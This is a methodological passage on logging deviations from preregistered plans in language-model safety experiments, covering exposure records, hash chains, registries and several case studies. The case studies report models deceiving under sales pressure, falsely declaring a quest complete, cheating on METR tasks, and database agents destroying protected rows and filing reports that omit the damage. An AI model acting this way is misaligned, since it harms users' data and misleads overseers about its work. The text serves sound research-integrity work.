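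Ten fields are too many for a trivial departure. One of Nicolaysen's entries only records that the logs went to a different directory than the planned command specified. One line is enough for that, as long as it includes the time and the exposure.

### Why exposure matters most

A patient reader can often recover the other fields. Comparing the plan with the analysis script would show that the team kept the empty outputs, and the saved files would show what difference that made. But no file records what the lead researcher had read before agreeing, so a reader cannot tell whether the results could have influenced the choice.

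*What Does a Harness Repair?* has a table of deviations that bear on a result, with a column headed "Seen" for what the researchers had already seen. For two script crashes, they had seen none of the study's outputs, and for a change of graphics card, they had seen only pilot questions. Later entries read "counts only" and, towards the end, "all aggregates", meaning the summary results of the whole study.

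One of the "counts only" entries concerns a run in which the researchers deliberately sent a model the correct answers to find out whether replication would expose the fault. The fault triggered an automatic check that stopped the run, an outcome the plan did not cover. The researchers changed the check to record failures without stopping the run, then started again. They knew how many calls had failed the check but not how accurate the answers were, so they could hardly have chosen the change to favour a hypothesis. The repeat also reproduced all 3,700 calls of the stopped attempt exactly.

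An "all aggregates" entry needs more scrutiny. After the analysis, the researchers noticed that their plan stated a general decision rule and then listed two cases that didn't cover every possibility. One claim failed under the general rule but would have been inconclusive under the two listed cases. They settled on the general rule after seeing every result, but their analysis code already followed it, and the plan contained a hash of that code. This is good evidence that the choice predates the results, although outsiders can't check the code until the researchers release their repository.

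An exposure field should state exactly which counts the team had seen. In the sales study, a team that knew the 18 empty outputs were split 4 and 14 between the arms could tell which way the exclusion rule would push the comparison, because counting empty outputs as honest lowers the neutral arm's rate more. It could tell little from the total alone. A team that writes "counts only" should therefore say whether it had seen the counts by arm.

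It also helps to record which labels and results each person had seen. If a third member of the team had seen no labels, the team could have asked that person, without mentioning the result, to decide how to treat empty outputs. The entry would then list what that person had seen before making the decision and what the analyst had seen before proposing it. The proposal would still be outcome-dependent if the analyst raised the question only because the registered test had failed.

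### Writing at the time and correcting by addition

People who know how a study ended tend to remember their choices as more obvious than they were. They may also replace the original reason with a better one they thought of later. It is especially hard to reconstruct which results someone had seen before making a decision, because few people remember whether they opened a results file before or after a particular meeting. So the team should write each entry when it makes the decision, before acting on it if possible.

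When an entry in an append-only log turns out to be wrong, the team leaves it in place and adds another that refers to it. When all 20 of NorMistral's pilot answers proved uninterpretable, Nicolaysen recorded an amendment excluding the model from all comparisons. The next amendment repealed this, and the paper reports NorMistral like the other models. If Nicolaysen had deleted the first amendment, readers would not know that a poor pilot had put the model's inclusion in doubt.

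A correction can also expose an error in the protocol. Nicolaysen's protocol states that the hosted models ran one at a time, but the run logs show that two of them overlapped for just under two minutes. A later deviation entry records the overlap, which probably made no difference to the answers.

Late entries also need to go at the end of the log. *What Does a Harness Repair?* has a separate log of every contact that the researchers, their tools or outside services have with held-out test material. The researchers normally write each entry before the contact happens, but they missed an AI system's review of the draft paper. They added it later as entry 60, although the review took place before the event in entry 58. The entries are numbered in the order they were written, and the text gives the order of events. Moving the late entry into chronological order would have hidden the delay.

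### How a hash chain reveals an altered entry

An old entry in an ordinary text file can be changed without leaving a trace in the file. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, contrast digital files with a bound laboratory notebook. If a scientist fills its numbered, sewn-in pages in order and leaves none blank, it is hard to remove or insert a page without leaving signs. A team can make changes to a digital file detectable with a cryptographic hash function.

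A hash function, H, computes a short fingerprint of a file, like the one a plan uses to identify a checkpoint. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 characters however long the file is, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

A chain applies the function to each entry together with the hash before it. Let h₀ be the hash of the frozen plan and e₁ to e₅ the text of five log entries. The team computes

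h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

so that h₁ depends on the plan and the first entry, h₂ depends on h₁ and the second entry, and so on. It stores each hash beside its entry. The last hash, h₅, then depends on the plan and on every word of all five entries, in order.

Suppose someone later edits entry 3, the one about empty outputs, to say that nobody had seen any results. A reader checks the log as follows:

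1. The reader hashes the plan and recomputes h₁ and h₂. Both match the stored values.
2. The reader computes H(h₂, e₃) with the edited text. The result differs from the stored h₃, which exposes the edit.
3. If the editor has also replaced the stored h₃, entry 3 passes. But the stored h₄ came from the old h₃, so the check now fails at entry 4.
4. If the editor has replaced h₄ as well, the check fails at entry 5.
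5. If the editor has replaced all three hashes, the log is consistent again. Only someone who kept the original h₅ can see that the last hash has changed.

The calculation uses the exact characters in each file, so even a changed line break will make a genuine entry fail verification. Saving each entry as its own file and never reformatting it avoids this.

### What a chain cannot reveal

Step 5 is the main weakness. A computer can recalculate five hashes in far less than a second, so a team that has not shared its chain with anyone can rewrite the whole log at any time.

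A team can also drop entries from the end of the log. If it removes entries 4 and 5, the first three still form a valid chain. Or it can keep two logs, one stating that the decision about empty outputs came before the results and one stating that it came after, and show readers whichever suits it. Readers also can't use the chain to detect entries that were never made or entries that are false, since a false statement about exposure still produces a valid hash.

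Publishing the latest hash solves part of this. If the team publicly posts "five entries" and h₅ on 14 May, it can no longer rewrite or drop any of those entries without creating a mismatch. It can still change later entries until it posts again, so a team that posts weekly has up to a week to rewrite them.

A team could keep two logs, post hashes of both in obscure places, and later point to only one. To prevent this, the team can state in its plan where it will post the hashes. Posted hashes can't reveal a deviation that nobody logged, so readers have to look for evidence of it in other records, such as run logs and bills.

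The posted hash also needs a date that the team does not control. Haber and Stornetta proposed a service that receives the hash of a client's document, which keeps the contents private, and returns a signed certificate with the time. Each certificate contains a link to the previous one, computed with a hash function. A false certificate would have to fit between its neighbours, which other clients hold, so it would be hard even for the service to backdate one. Their alternative scheme replaces the central service with a large group of people who can sign documents. The document's own hash determines which members must sign it, so a forger cannot choose signers who would cooperate.

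Certificate Transparency applies append-only logs to the web on a large scale. Browsers use digital certificates to check that a website is genuine, but a certificate authority can issue a site's certificate to the wrong party by mistake or under attack. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes public logs that anyone can check for certificates that should not exist. A log's operator regularly signs a single hash that covers all its entries. This hash comes from a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. The operator can use the tree to prove that the current log contains everything in an earlier version, in the same order. The proof needs only a few hashes, even for millions of entries.

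A research log is short enough for a reader to recompute the whole chain, so it doesn't need a tree like the one in Certificate Transparency. Two other features of that system are more useful to a research team. First, a log's operator could show different versions to different people, so observers must compare the signed hashes they receive. A research team could do the same, so it should post its hash where everyone sees the same page. Second, major browsers reject most certificates that lack evidence of logging, which gives website owners a reason to make sure theirs are logged. A team can imitate this with an analysis script that won't run unless its settings match either the plan or a numbered log entry. Someone could still bypass the script, but it would catch forgetfulness, which probably explains many missing entries.

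Publishing a hash can reveal the hashed text if there are only a few possibilities for what it says. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, the researchers accidentally uploaded lists of hashes to an AI system that was reviewing their material. Some of the hashes came from requests that included the correct answer to a test question, so anyone who knew the rest of such a request could have tried each possible answer until the hash matched. The researchers excluded the seven affected questions from every analysis, although the reviewer reported that it had not opened the lists. A short log entry such as "we predict a significant result" is just as easy to guess. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing, and keeping that string private until the text is public, prevents this.

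### Where to keep the log

The storage place determines who sets the date and whether an outsider can detect a change.

| Place | Who sets the date | If the team changes an old entry | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local file | The team's computer | No trace remains | Nothing |
| Private Git repository | The team's computer | Later commit hashes change, but no outsider has the old ones | Nothing before release |
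| Public Git repository | The team's computer, for each commit | Anyone who kept an old copy can see the change | The history, against old copies |
| Registry, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) | The registry | The earlier version remains | Text and date, once public |
| Archive with a DOI, such as Zenodo | The archive | The new version gets its own DOI and the old one remains | Text and date of each public version |

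Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, builds a hash chain. Every saved version, or commit, has a hash that covers the files, the message, the dates and the hash of the previous commit. But the dates come from the user's computer, and users can set any date by hand. Git also has ordinary commands for rewriting old commits, which many programmers use to tidy their work. A Git history therefore shows the order in which the team presents its work, which may differ from the order in which the team did it. The history becomes stronger evidence once someone outside the team has a copy.

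A registry supplies its own date and keeps a fixed copy. OSF lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years, which protects unpublished ideas but also allows a team to register several plans and later mention only one. An archive such as Zenodo gives every version a permanent identifier (a DOI) and links the versions together. Both suit documents that rarely change, and few teams would create a new version for every small entry. A team could reasonably keep the log in Git and post its latest hash to a registry or archive at the freeze, again before anyone compares the arms, and again before submission.

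Publishing a hash only in the final paper proves much less. *What Does a Harness Repair?* includes the plan for its first study, which was frozen in a private repository, along with the plan's hash. A reader can confirm that the two match, but not when the plan was written, because both became public with the results. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can independently check the freeze time. They registered their fourth plan on OSF, which supplied an outside date.

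### Three studies and their evidence of timing

Of the three, Kassis has the least evidence of when the plan was written. The plan for *Scientific Agents* was a local file timestamped 14:20 on 4 September 2026, about 35 minutes before the first main run. Kassis committed it to version control the next morning, after the original set of runs. A single command can give a file any timestamp, and Kassis has not released the evaluation code or the item-level records. Readers therefore have to take Kassis's word for the order of events, though Kassis is open about the evidence for the timing.

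Kassis works for K-Dense, the company behind the 503 sets of professional instructions in the study. Compared with a one-line prompt, the instructions changed average accuracy by −0.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2) and made a successful call cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. Kassis's word is easier to accept because someone who rewrote a plan to help the company would be unlikely to choose this outcome. If the instructions had performed better, the same timestamp would have been a serious problem, and a team cannot know its result in advance. Posting a hash of the file before the first run would have taken a few minutes.

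Bronder has better evidence. In this study, a language model plays a text adventure and must eventually declare whether it has completed its quest. The game program tracks the actual outcome, so it can score the declaration. Bronder kept the model fixed and changed features of the test, such as which declarations the model could make. Before the second series of games, Bronder committed the decision rules at 01:35:01 UTC on 9 July 2026 and launched the main run 18 seconds later. The run's log contains the identifier of that commit, and a flag shows that the code had no uncommitted changes.

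The identifier is a hash, so a log written at launch could contain it only if the commit already existed. This ties the rules to the run much more closely than two dates in a repository would. Bronder also argues that anyone forging the order would have to fabricate runs that lasted hours and produced millions of tokens, but this seems too strong. A forger could carry out a genuine run, read the results, write suitable rules, commit them, and then replace the identifier and the times in the log. The decision rules do not affect the game, so the transcripts would not contradict the edit. Bronder also published a list of hashes of all the logs, but it came out with the paper, so it can reveal only changes made after publication.

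The flag for uncommitted changes was set in a smaller run in the same series. In that run, Bronder told the model in one sentence how the game is won, and false declarations fell from 18 in 59 comparable games to none in 58. The flag shows that the exact code behind one of the largest effects in the paper is uncertain. Bronder discloses the flag and thinks the change was probably an unfinished script for reading out the results. If so, it hardly affects the count, which readers can repeat from the published logs. But the flag doesn't identify the changed files. A harness could save the uncommitted changes with the log, or block the run until someone commits them.

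Bronder drafted the rules for the first series while the run was in progress and reports that nobody had read any of its output. No identifier in a log can confirm this, because the claim is about what people had seen, not the order of files. Bronder plans to add outside timestamps and third-party registration for the next series.

Nicolaysen published the main plan on time but the list of models late. Nicolaysen posted the hypotheses and planned analysis to Zenodo at 16:18:04 UTC on 16 October 2026, before giving any model a question. The plan required the list to be published before any result. Nicolaysen committed it locally at 16:30:44, ten seconds before the first attempted run, but didn't publish it until the next day, after finishing the runs and the analysis and before releasing the results. The paper reports the delay as deviation D12.

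In the meantime, Nicolaysen had changed two of the five rows. Both changes concerned the template that formats a prompt for a local model. Nicolaysen made the one for NB-Llama after reading answers from a run in which 48 of the 99 answers stored so far had reached the token limit, and then discarded that run. The archive's date shows none of this, so a team could run ten models, pick five, and publish a list of those five in the same way. The commit history, which Nicolaysen released later, shows the original list and both changes, but its dates come from the author's own computer.

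There is no sign that Nicolaysen chose models by their results. The tests in that run were inconclusive or uninformative, so there was little to gain from doing so. The plan gave no criterion for choosing models, and the deviation still leaves that choice less well supported than the hypotheses.

For the second run, Nicolaysen chose models by a criterion committed in advance and published the plan, model list and code on Zenodo 79 seconds before the pilot began. The same problem then recurred on a smaller scale when Nicolaysen corrected a wrong file path in the run script and ran one of the tasks before publishing the corrected version. The list of deviations includes this too.

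### Registering in stages

A team that expects to change its plan can register more than once. In multi-stage registration, the team registers its original plan before collecting data, then registers any changes before each later stage they affect. Unlike a contingency rule, this doesn't require the team to foresee a change, only to make it before seeing the results that the change could influence.

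The first two studies in *What Does a Harness Repair?* used a private version of this. The researchers ran the experiment on one set of questions, recorded which configurations they had selected, and committed a hash of that record before the first call on the final test set. This step is easy to miss. In the fourth study, the researchers failed to commit another list of hashes in time, which led to deviation D001.

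The sales team could have handled the empty outputs in the same way. It would register the plan, collect the 400 answers, and store the record of which answer belongs to which arm in a separate file. It would then read the answers without that file, find the 18 empty ones, decide to count them as "not deceptive", and register an addendum before opening the file and running the test. The data and the p-value of 0.047 would be the same, but the team would have chosen the rule when it could not know which arm the rule would favour. The log entry would list the exposure as "all answers, without arms; no comparison". This works only if the answers don't reveal which arm they came from, for instance by mentioning a sales target.

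The registry's date shows that the addendum existed by a certain time, but not that the change came before the analysis. The team's own run logs are weak evidence of that order. Someone outside the team can provide stronger evidence by holding the file of arm assignments and releasing it only after the addendum appears in the registry.

Some designs provide evidence, without a helper, that answers were collected after registration. The protocol from Thomas and colleagues uses a model released after registration. A team can also register its plan and then assign scenarios to arms using a public random number published later, such as those the US standards institute NIST publishes every minute. If the assignment matches that number, the team cannot have collected those answers before registering. The team could still have tried the experiment privately first, with a different assignment.

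## Common departures in language-model safety experiments

The sales team's change to how it handled empty outputs is one of a few kinds of departure that recur in language-model experiments. Each kind has different causes and requires a few details in the log beyond the date, the reason and the exposure.

Several of these departures occurred in *IatroBench*, which tests whether language models tell doctors things that they withhold from patients. *IatroBench* has 60 medical scenarios, 44 of which form 22 matched pairs. In one pair, a patient with ten days of alprazolam left asks how to taper off it in one version, and a psychiatrist asks about such a patient in the other. A grader scores what each answer leaves out, from 0 for an answer that offers a workable way forward to 4 for one that doesn't engage at all. The framing gap is the score for the patient's version minus the score for the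 doctor's, so a positive gap means that the model left out more when a patient asked. In the main run, each of six models answered every scenario ten times, for a total of 3,600 answers.

### Replaced models and changed prompts

Teams replace a model when its host retires it, when it costs too much or when it can't do the task. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten language-model agents in a residential facility where events become increasingly coercive. Some agents had instructions to refuse harmful acts and protect others. In the first study, adding more agents with these instructions lowered an index of group pathology in English but raised it in Japanese, a reversal Fukui calls "alignment backfire". The fourth study repeated the experiment with three model families. Fukui concludes that the benefit in English holds across models, while the reversal in Japanese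 depends on the model.

Fukui registered the fourth study and documented two updates to the registration for model substitutions, so readers know that the models changed. But a claim about which effects hold across models depends on which models are compared, and with only three, replacing one could change the conclusion. For each substitution, the log should identify the old and new models, list the other candidates, and state how many answers the old model had already produced and who had read them. Otherwise a team could drop a model that contradicted its claim and blame a technical problem.

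Even a newer model from the same company can behave very differently. *IatroBench*, which included small exploratory tests of an older and a newer OpenAI model, found a framing gap of +0.82 for GPT-4o, −0.52 for GPT-5.2 and −1.27 for GPT-5.4. The two negative values mostly reflect empty answers, and the exploratory tests are too small to establish a trend. Still, a team that had to switch from GPT-4o to one of these successors partway through a study would have combined results with opposite signs.

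Researchers change prompts more often than models because prompts are easier to change. *IatroBench* specified no system prompt in its plan but added "You are a helpful AI assistant" for every model and both framings. The added sentence could have favoured one framing only if the models reacted to it differently depending on who was asking. Nobody can tell whether they did without a run that omits the sentence.

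It is hard to guess how much a prompt change will affect results. In Bronder's text adventure, one added sentence eliminated the model's false declarations. *Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice among three registered wordings of a question changed the main accuracy score by at most 1.1 points. That study tests Jev, a commercial model that returns a label and a probability instead of text, on sentiment and emotion in Indonesia's regional languages, not on safety. When a team must change a prompt, it can run both wordings on the same small set of tasks and log the difference.

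The log also needs the full text of the original and revised prompts, the number of other wordings the team tried, and a record of which prompt produced each answer. Revising a prompt in response to the answers can favour the hypothesis, because the team may stop revising when the expected pattern appears. If the prompt changes when one arm is nearer completion than the other, the arms also differ in wording as well as in the condition under study.

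### Empty, refused and truncated outputs

A plan may have no rule for a kind of unusable output because nobody expected it, or it may have a rule that seems wrong once the outputs arrive. *IatroBench* preregistered a rule to exclude empty outputs but instead scored them 4, the worst rating for omission.

The choice made little difference for five of the models, but GPT-5.2 returned no text for 86 of its 600 prompts in the main run. In the matched pairs, 73 of the 220 prompts from doctors (33.2%) got an empty output, compared with none of the 220 from patients. The main analysis uses a smaller set of scored answers, mostly from a pilot. In that set, GPT-5.2 has 18 empty outputs, 17 of them for doctors.

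| GPT-5.2 result | As run, empty outputs scored 4 | Registered rule, empty outputs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Mean omission score, all scored answers | 1.13 | 0.64 |
| Mean score, patient version | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| Mean score, doctor version | 1.61 | 0.53 |
| Framing gap | −0.52 | +0.41 |
| Pairs in the comparison | 20 | 17 |

In the study as run, GPT-5.2 appears to withhold more from doctors than from patients, but under the registered rule it withholds more from patients, as the other five models do.

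The departure also affected the first hypothesis, which was that every model's median omission score exceeds 0.5. All six models pass in the analysis as run, but only five pass under the registered specification, with GPT-5.2 failing (p = 0.08). The researchers also tested individual answers instead of the scenario averages the plan called for, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the empty outputs alone.

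Scoring the empty outputs as 4 raised GPT-5.2's omission score, which supports the hypothesis that all models omit too much but reverses the gap that the researchers had predicted. They are therefore unlikely to have chosen the rule to improve their results overall. They also report both versions, and their overall estimate of the gap excludes GPT-5.2.

Both rules are defensible because they measure different things. Scoring a blank page as 4 reflects that the doctor received no help. Excluding blank pages shows how GPT-5.2 treats the two groups when it does answer, but it also removes three pairs from the comparison, because the only scored answer to the doctor's version in each pair was empty. If the model returns blank pages most often on certain topics, the remaining pairs may not represent the full set.

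The best treatment depends partly on why the outputs were empty, and nobody can now find out. In 85 of the 86 cases, GPT-5.2 had used all 2,048 tokens it was allowed. The researchers' code labelled these outputs "content-filtered" only because they had no text and had used more than 100 tokens. A filter may have removed the text, or the model may have reached the limit before producing any. The host's stated reason for ending each answer could have helped distinguish these cases, but the researchers didn't save it. A team should log that reason for every output, along with the tokens used, the number of affected outputs in each arm, and the result under both rules.

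Truncated answers are easier to overlook because they contain text that a grader can score. In the alprazolam pair, four of the five scored answers that Claude Opus gave the psychiatrist stopped mid-sentence at the token limit. A grader looking for omissions could penalise an answer for advice that the limit cut off. Here, that would have made the psychiatrist's answers look worse and reduced the gap. In a study that predicted worse answers for doctors, it would have favoured the hypothesis. Refusals raise the same difficulty. In the tampering experiment, dropping three refused tasks made the result significant.

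The choice of what counts as a valid success can change an estimate more than twentyfold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. These figures are not a deviation from a registered plan. But if a team had registered one of the three rules and switched to another after seeing the estimates, it could have reported a very different time horizon.

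### Changed graders

A team may change its grader because the old one makes obvious mistakes, or because the host updates or retires it. *IatroBench* shows how much the choice can matter, because several language models graded its answers. The main grader was Claude Opus 4.6, which worked through a checklist of actions that a good answer should mention. A second grader, Gemini 3 Flash, and three others used a simpler set of scoring rules. The average gap for the five models other than GPT-5.2 varied with the grader:

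| Grader | Framing gap |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the checklist | +0.38 |
| Claude Opus with the simpler rules | +0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.07 |

The uncertainty intervals for the last two include zero. The graders scored different sets of answers, and three of them each scored only about a tenth of the main run, so some of the variation is chance. Even so, a team free to change graders after seeing results like these could report either a clear gap or no reliable gap.

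The researchers never ran their planned check of the main grader against physicians. On the seven answers that the main grader and two physicians all scored, the grader's average omission score was 1.43, while the physicians averaged 0.14 and 0.00. Seven answers are too few to replace the check, and the physicians used the simpler rules, which cap the score at 1 if an answer offers the user any workable step. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the full check could have led to a revision.

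The released score file also contains replaced scores. Five records for empty GPT-5.2 answers from the pilot contain scores for answers from the main run instead. Someone graded those answers in a single prompt with shortened grading rules, after reformatting all five answers and editing three. The paper's analyses use the original records, and the paper notes the replacements. Without that note, a reader who recomputed the results from the released file would get different numbers and not know why.

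A grader can also be an ordinary program. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides the damage?*, gave small language models tasks on nine database systems, such as clearing out test data. A program compared each database before and after to identify what the agent had destroyed. It also searched the agents' commands and reports for patterns, and reviews after the first results found that some were wrong.

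One pattern was meant to detect final reports that failed to mention the damage an agent had caused. It flagged 49 of the 616 reports written after damaging trials. Kaya and colleagues read all 49 and found that 23 were accurate. Reclassifying these reduced the share of damaging trials without a usable account, including trials with no report, from 23.3% to 20.2%. The researchers did not reread the other 567 reports, some of which may have been misleading. Their correction could therefore only lower the figure, and they rightly describe 20.2% as a lower bound.

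Another pattern counted attempts to destroy data but missed some commands in four of the database systems. With the original pattern, variation between systems was 4.1 times the variation between models, which met the registered criterion for saying that systems differed more. Adding the missed commands for Valkey and OpenSearch reduced the ratio to about 2.9, though the count still misses some commands for MongoDB and Kafka. Also restricting the count to tasks with a built-in hazard reduced the ratio to 1.9, with an interval that included 1. The researchers kept the registered verdict and labelled the recounts post hoc, so readers can see that the verdict depends on a flawed measure.

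Whenever the team changes the grader, it should regrade every arm, keep both sets of labels, and log how many labels changed in each direction and in each arm. Regrading only the surprising answers favours the hypothesis, because grading mistakes that support it go uncorrected.

### Harness bugs

Bugs are unavoidable, and fixing one is usually right. The main danger is that researchers search harder for bugs when a result disappoints them. If they stop searching once the numbers look right, the remaining bugs will tend to be ones that push results toward what they expected. It therefore matters when and how a team found a bug.

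Fadli and colleagues fixed two bugs before they could have seen any result that the fixes would affect. Before the first test call, they corrected a code option that would have run some models on a sample of the test sentences instead of the full set. They also corrected a configuration error that had stopped a series of training runs before learning began, and they did so before training any of the affected models. Neither fix could have been a reaction to a model's test score, so a short log entry is enough.

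They found a third problem after computing the results. They had retrained another model, Laya, on sets of 10 to 500 labelled sentences to see how many it needed to match Jev. With 50 or fewer, the training had done nothing, and the retrained model's predictions were 99% to 100% identical to the original's. The model processed sentences in batches of 64, so these small sets allowed only four updates, and the software had most likely skipped all four.

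The researchers excluded these points from Laya's learning curve after seeing the results, so this exclusion needs more justification than the earlier fixes, and they provide it. The near-identical predictions are evidence of failed training, whatever the scores were. The exclusion also doesn't change the conclusion, because Laya still scored below Jev with 500 sentences. If it had removed the only points that contradicted a hypothesis, readers would reasonably have wanted a rerun with smaller batches. A log of completed updates would have revealed the failure during training, before anyone saw a test score.

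Bugs can also occur after data collection, when a team combines files. Two earlier versions of *IatroBench* compared the main grader's scores for some answers with the second grader's scores for different answers to the same prompts, and reported kappas of 0.045 and 0.066. After the researchers matched the scores to the same answers, kappa was 0.014. The correction did not change the conclusion that the two graders barely agree. But the mismatch would also have lowered the agreement between two good graders, so the bug favoured the researchers' claim that the second grader overlooks omissions.

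For each bug, the team should log the code before and after the fix, the outputs from the faulty version, and what led them to look for the bug. They should keep the old outputs after any rerun. When a bug affects only part of a study, fixing and rerunning that part alone can create a difference between the arms, particularly if the hosted model has changed in the meantime.

### Retried calls

Requests to hosted models can fail because of rate limits, network faults and timeouts. Fadli and colleagues retried calls after quota or network failures, but never reran an invalid answer. They marked unparseable answers as wrong, which affected at most 0.086% of the answers from any system. An invalid answer is part of the model's behaviour, unlike a quota failure, which gives no evidence of what the model would have answered.

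Some failures fall between the two. In the sales study, the plan allows up to three retries if a request fails. Suppose the host's safety filter blocks half of all deceptive answers and returns an error, which the harness treats as a failed request. If the model would deceive in 30% of its answers under pressure, then on each attempt 15% of answers are deceptive and get through, 15% are deceptive and blocked, and 70% are honest. The harness tries again after each block, so the recorded share of deceptive answers is

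0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70) = 17.6%

In the neutral arm, a true rate of 20% becomes 10 / 90, or 11.1%. The difference between the arms shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.5, even though the team has followed its plan. A developer hoping for a reassuring result would have no reason to investigate the smaller difference.

The team can detect this only if the harness saves every failed attempt with its arm, error code and any returned text. The team should compare failure counts between the arms before it tests the hypothesis. Raising the retry limit partway through is a deviation, and the log should list the requests that received extra attempts.

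Leaving out failed calls can also distort a result. In *IatroBench*, seven scenarios have no GPT-5.2 score from the main grader because quota failures left no answer to grade. Six of the seven are in one category, which compares identical symptoms in people with different access to care. The results therefore provide little evidence of how GPT-5.2 performs in that category.

### Reused pilot data

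Reusing pilot answers is tempting when money or time runs short. The *IatroBench* plan called for the main grader to score every answer in the main run and barred pilot data from the analysis. The main grader scored only 245 of the 3,600 answers. Most of the results combine those scores with 540 from a pilot that used 18 of the scenarios, so 69% of the scores behind them are pilot data.

Pilot data can favour a hypothesis because researchers use pilots to make their experiment work. *IatroBench* kept a scenario (apart from the controls) only if it had triggered caution in at least four models during pilots. Some of that caution will have been due to chance, which inflates the result if the answers used to select a scenario also count as evidence. New answers to the same scenario are less affected, because the same chance results are unlikely to recur.

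The paper reports pilot and main-run results separately for one hypothesis, that the second grader overlooks omissions. Among answers that the main grader scored 1 or more, the second grader scored 84.4% as 0 in the pilot and 90.6% as 0 in the main run. Including the pilot data therefore weakened this result slightly. The framing gap also has some independent support, because the second grader scored the full main run and its scores show a gap of +0.22, though mostly in Llama 4's answers.

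Another prominent result is based entirely on pilot data, which the plan had excluded. Models mentioned 13.1 percentage points fewer of the actions that conflict with their safety training when a patient asked than when a doctor did, and all 2,484 grades behind this comparison came from the pilot. A team that reuses pilot data should log which answers it reused and which design choices they had influenced, then report the results with and without those answers.

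Calling exploratory work preregistered makes its results look confirmatory. The abstract of *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* describes all four studies as preregistered, but Fukui writes in the methods section that the first was exploratory and that its main finding, a reversal between English and Japanese, was unanticipated. The later registered studies followed up on that reversal.

### Redefined and unmeasured outcomes

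A team can also depart from its plan by changing what it measures or by failing to measure what it planned to. Kaya and colleagues marked some database rows as protected. Their primary outcome was the permanent loss of those rows, meaning loss that remained after the database's own recovery tools had run.

The researchers counted altered rows as lost, as well as missing ones. According to their record, they decided this on 8 October, before any pilot, but they didn't log it until 30 October, more than two weeks after the first tables of results. This wider definition can only add losses, and it may add more for one system than for another. Another entry dated 8 October supports their account, because it specifies which fields to compare when checking whether a row has changed. Specifying those fields would have had little purpose if altered rows didn't count as lost. A dated copy of the scoring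 program from before the main run would be stronger evidence.

The recovery step turned out to do nothing during the main run. This made no difference for seven of the nine systems, which had no built-in way to undo the damage under the study's settings. For the other two, ClickHouse and Cassandra, the researchers replayed the agents' commands after seeing the first results and ran the recovery tools. Trials with a loss fell from 62 to none for Cassandra and from 68 to 17 for ClickHouse, out of about 432 each. The repair brought the study closer to its plan, which had specified recovery, but the researchers chose the details late and ran the tools within seconds of the damage. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for only eight minutes by default, so an operator who noticed the mistake after that could lose more.

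In one experiment with an AI agent, the researchers added a narrower measure of data loss after seeing the results. The registered measure counted a permanent loss even when the agent had destroyed protected rows only in a backup copy, as it had in 215 of the 392 trials with a loss under the default permissions. On that measure, restricting the agent's permissions in PostgreSQL cut losses from 13.7% of trials to 5.1%. When the researchers counted only original rows, the figure was 4.9% with or without the restrictions. Counting backups is reasonable because people rely on them, and counting only originals is also reasonable, but choosing one measure after seeing the results would decide whether the restrictions appear to work. The researchers report both and label the second post hoc.

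The researchers had registered a secondary outcome for whether agents revealed protected rows in their output, but they never wrote the code to measure it, which they recorded on 31 October. A missing outcome can favour a paper's conclusion if the team saw the result, disliked it and dropped it. Here the researchers say they never computed the outcome, and they released every trial record, so someone else could still do so. A log entry should state whether anyone had seen even a partial result and whether the saved data would still allow the measurement.

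The researchers also left out a planned human check of the scoring program. Two rating sheets exist, but the researchers hadn't documented the rating process well enough to treat the ratings as independent. No reported number depends on the sheets, but the program has no human validation, which matters more because several of its patterns proved faulty.

A team can catch most omissions of this kind before the main run by running the whole analysis on invented data and checking that every outcome in the plan appears in the results. An outcome with no code will be blank in the results, and if a recovery step does nothing, the damage it was meant to repair will still be there.

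## Deciding what a departure does to a result

Once a departure is in the log, the team must decide whether the claim it affects can still count as confirmatory. Four questions settle most cases:

1. When the team decided on the change, had anyone involved seen something that showed which way it would push the result?
2. Did circumstances force the change?
3. Could the change alter the estimate?
4. Can the team still run the registered analysis on unaltered data?

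Exposure comes first because a team cannot steer towards a result it cannot foresee. But the team also needs evidence of the order of events. Meta-Research Center's *Multi-Stage Registration* describes an imaginary researcher who collects extra participants and removes some data before running any analysis. He reports both changes but still loses the confirmatory label, because readers have only his word for the timing. This is harsh, but he could have given readers a better reason to believe him by keeping a log and posting its hash to a registry before the analysis.

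Circumstances force a change if the team could not have followed the plan, whatever the results. The Center for Open Science, which runs the OSF registry, gives the example of a sample that is smaller than planned. This is often harmless if the researchers tried hard to recruit and did not stop after looking at the data. Suppose the sales team had run out of money after 320 of its 400 scenarios, with 160 in each arm. The test would still have had a 5% false-positive rate, but its chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30% would have fallen from 64% to 54%.

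A team forced to leave its plan usually still has some choice about what to do instead, such as which model to use in place of one it has lost. In the fourth study of *What Does a Harness Repair?*, the host of a rented machine never freed the graphics card that the researchers needed, so they copied the disks to another machine. Their plan allowed one change of card, and only before the first call of the replication stage, so they could not have tried several cards and kept the one with the best replication results.

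Where possible, the team should calculate whether a change could alter the estimate. If it saved the outputs, it can run the analysis both as planned and as changed. If some data are missing, it can recalculate the estimate using the most and least favourable values they could have taken. If it changed a prompt, it needs to collect new answers to the original wording.

The possible answers lead to four outcomes:

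| Situation | Status of the claim |
|---|---|
| The change cannot affect any request, output, label or analysis | Confirmatory, with a note of the change |
| The team changed the analysis but can still run the registered one | The registered result is confirmatory. The new one is exploratory, unless an addendum fixed it before any relevant exposure |
| The team cannot run the registered analysis, and it chose the replacement before any relevant exposure or had only one option | Confirmatory for the revised claim, such as a claim about the successor model |
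| The team cannot run the registered analysis, and it chose among several replacements after relevant exposure | Exploratory |

### Twenty empty answers

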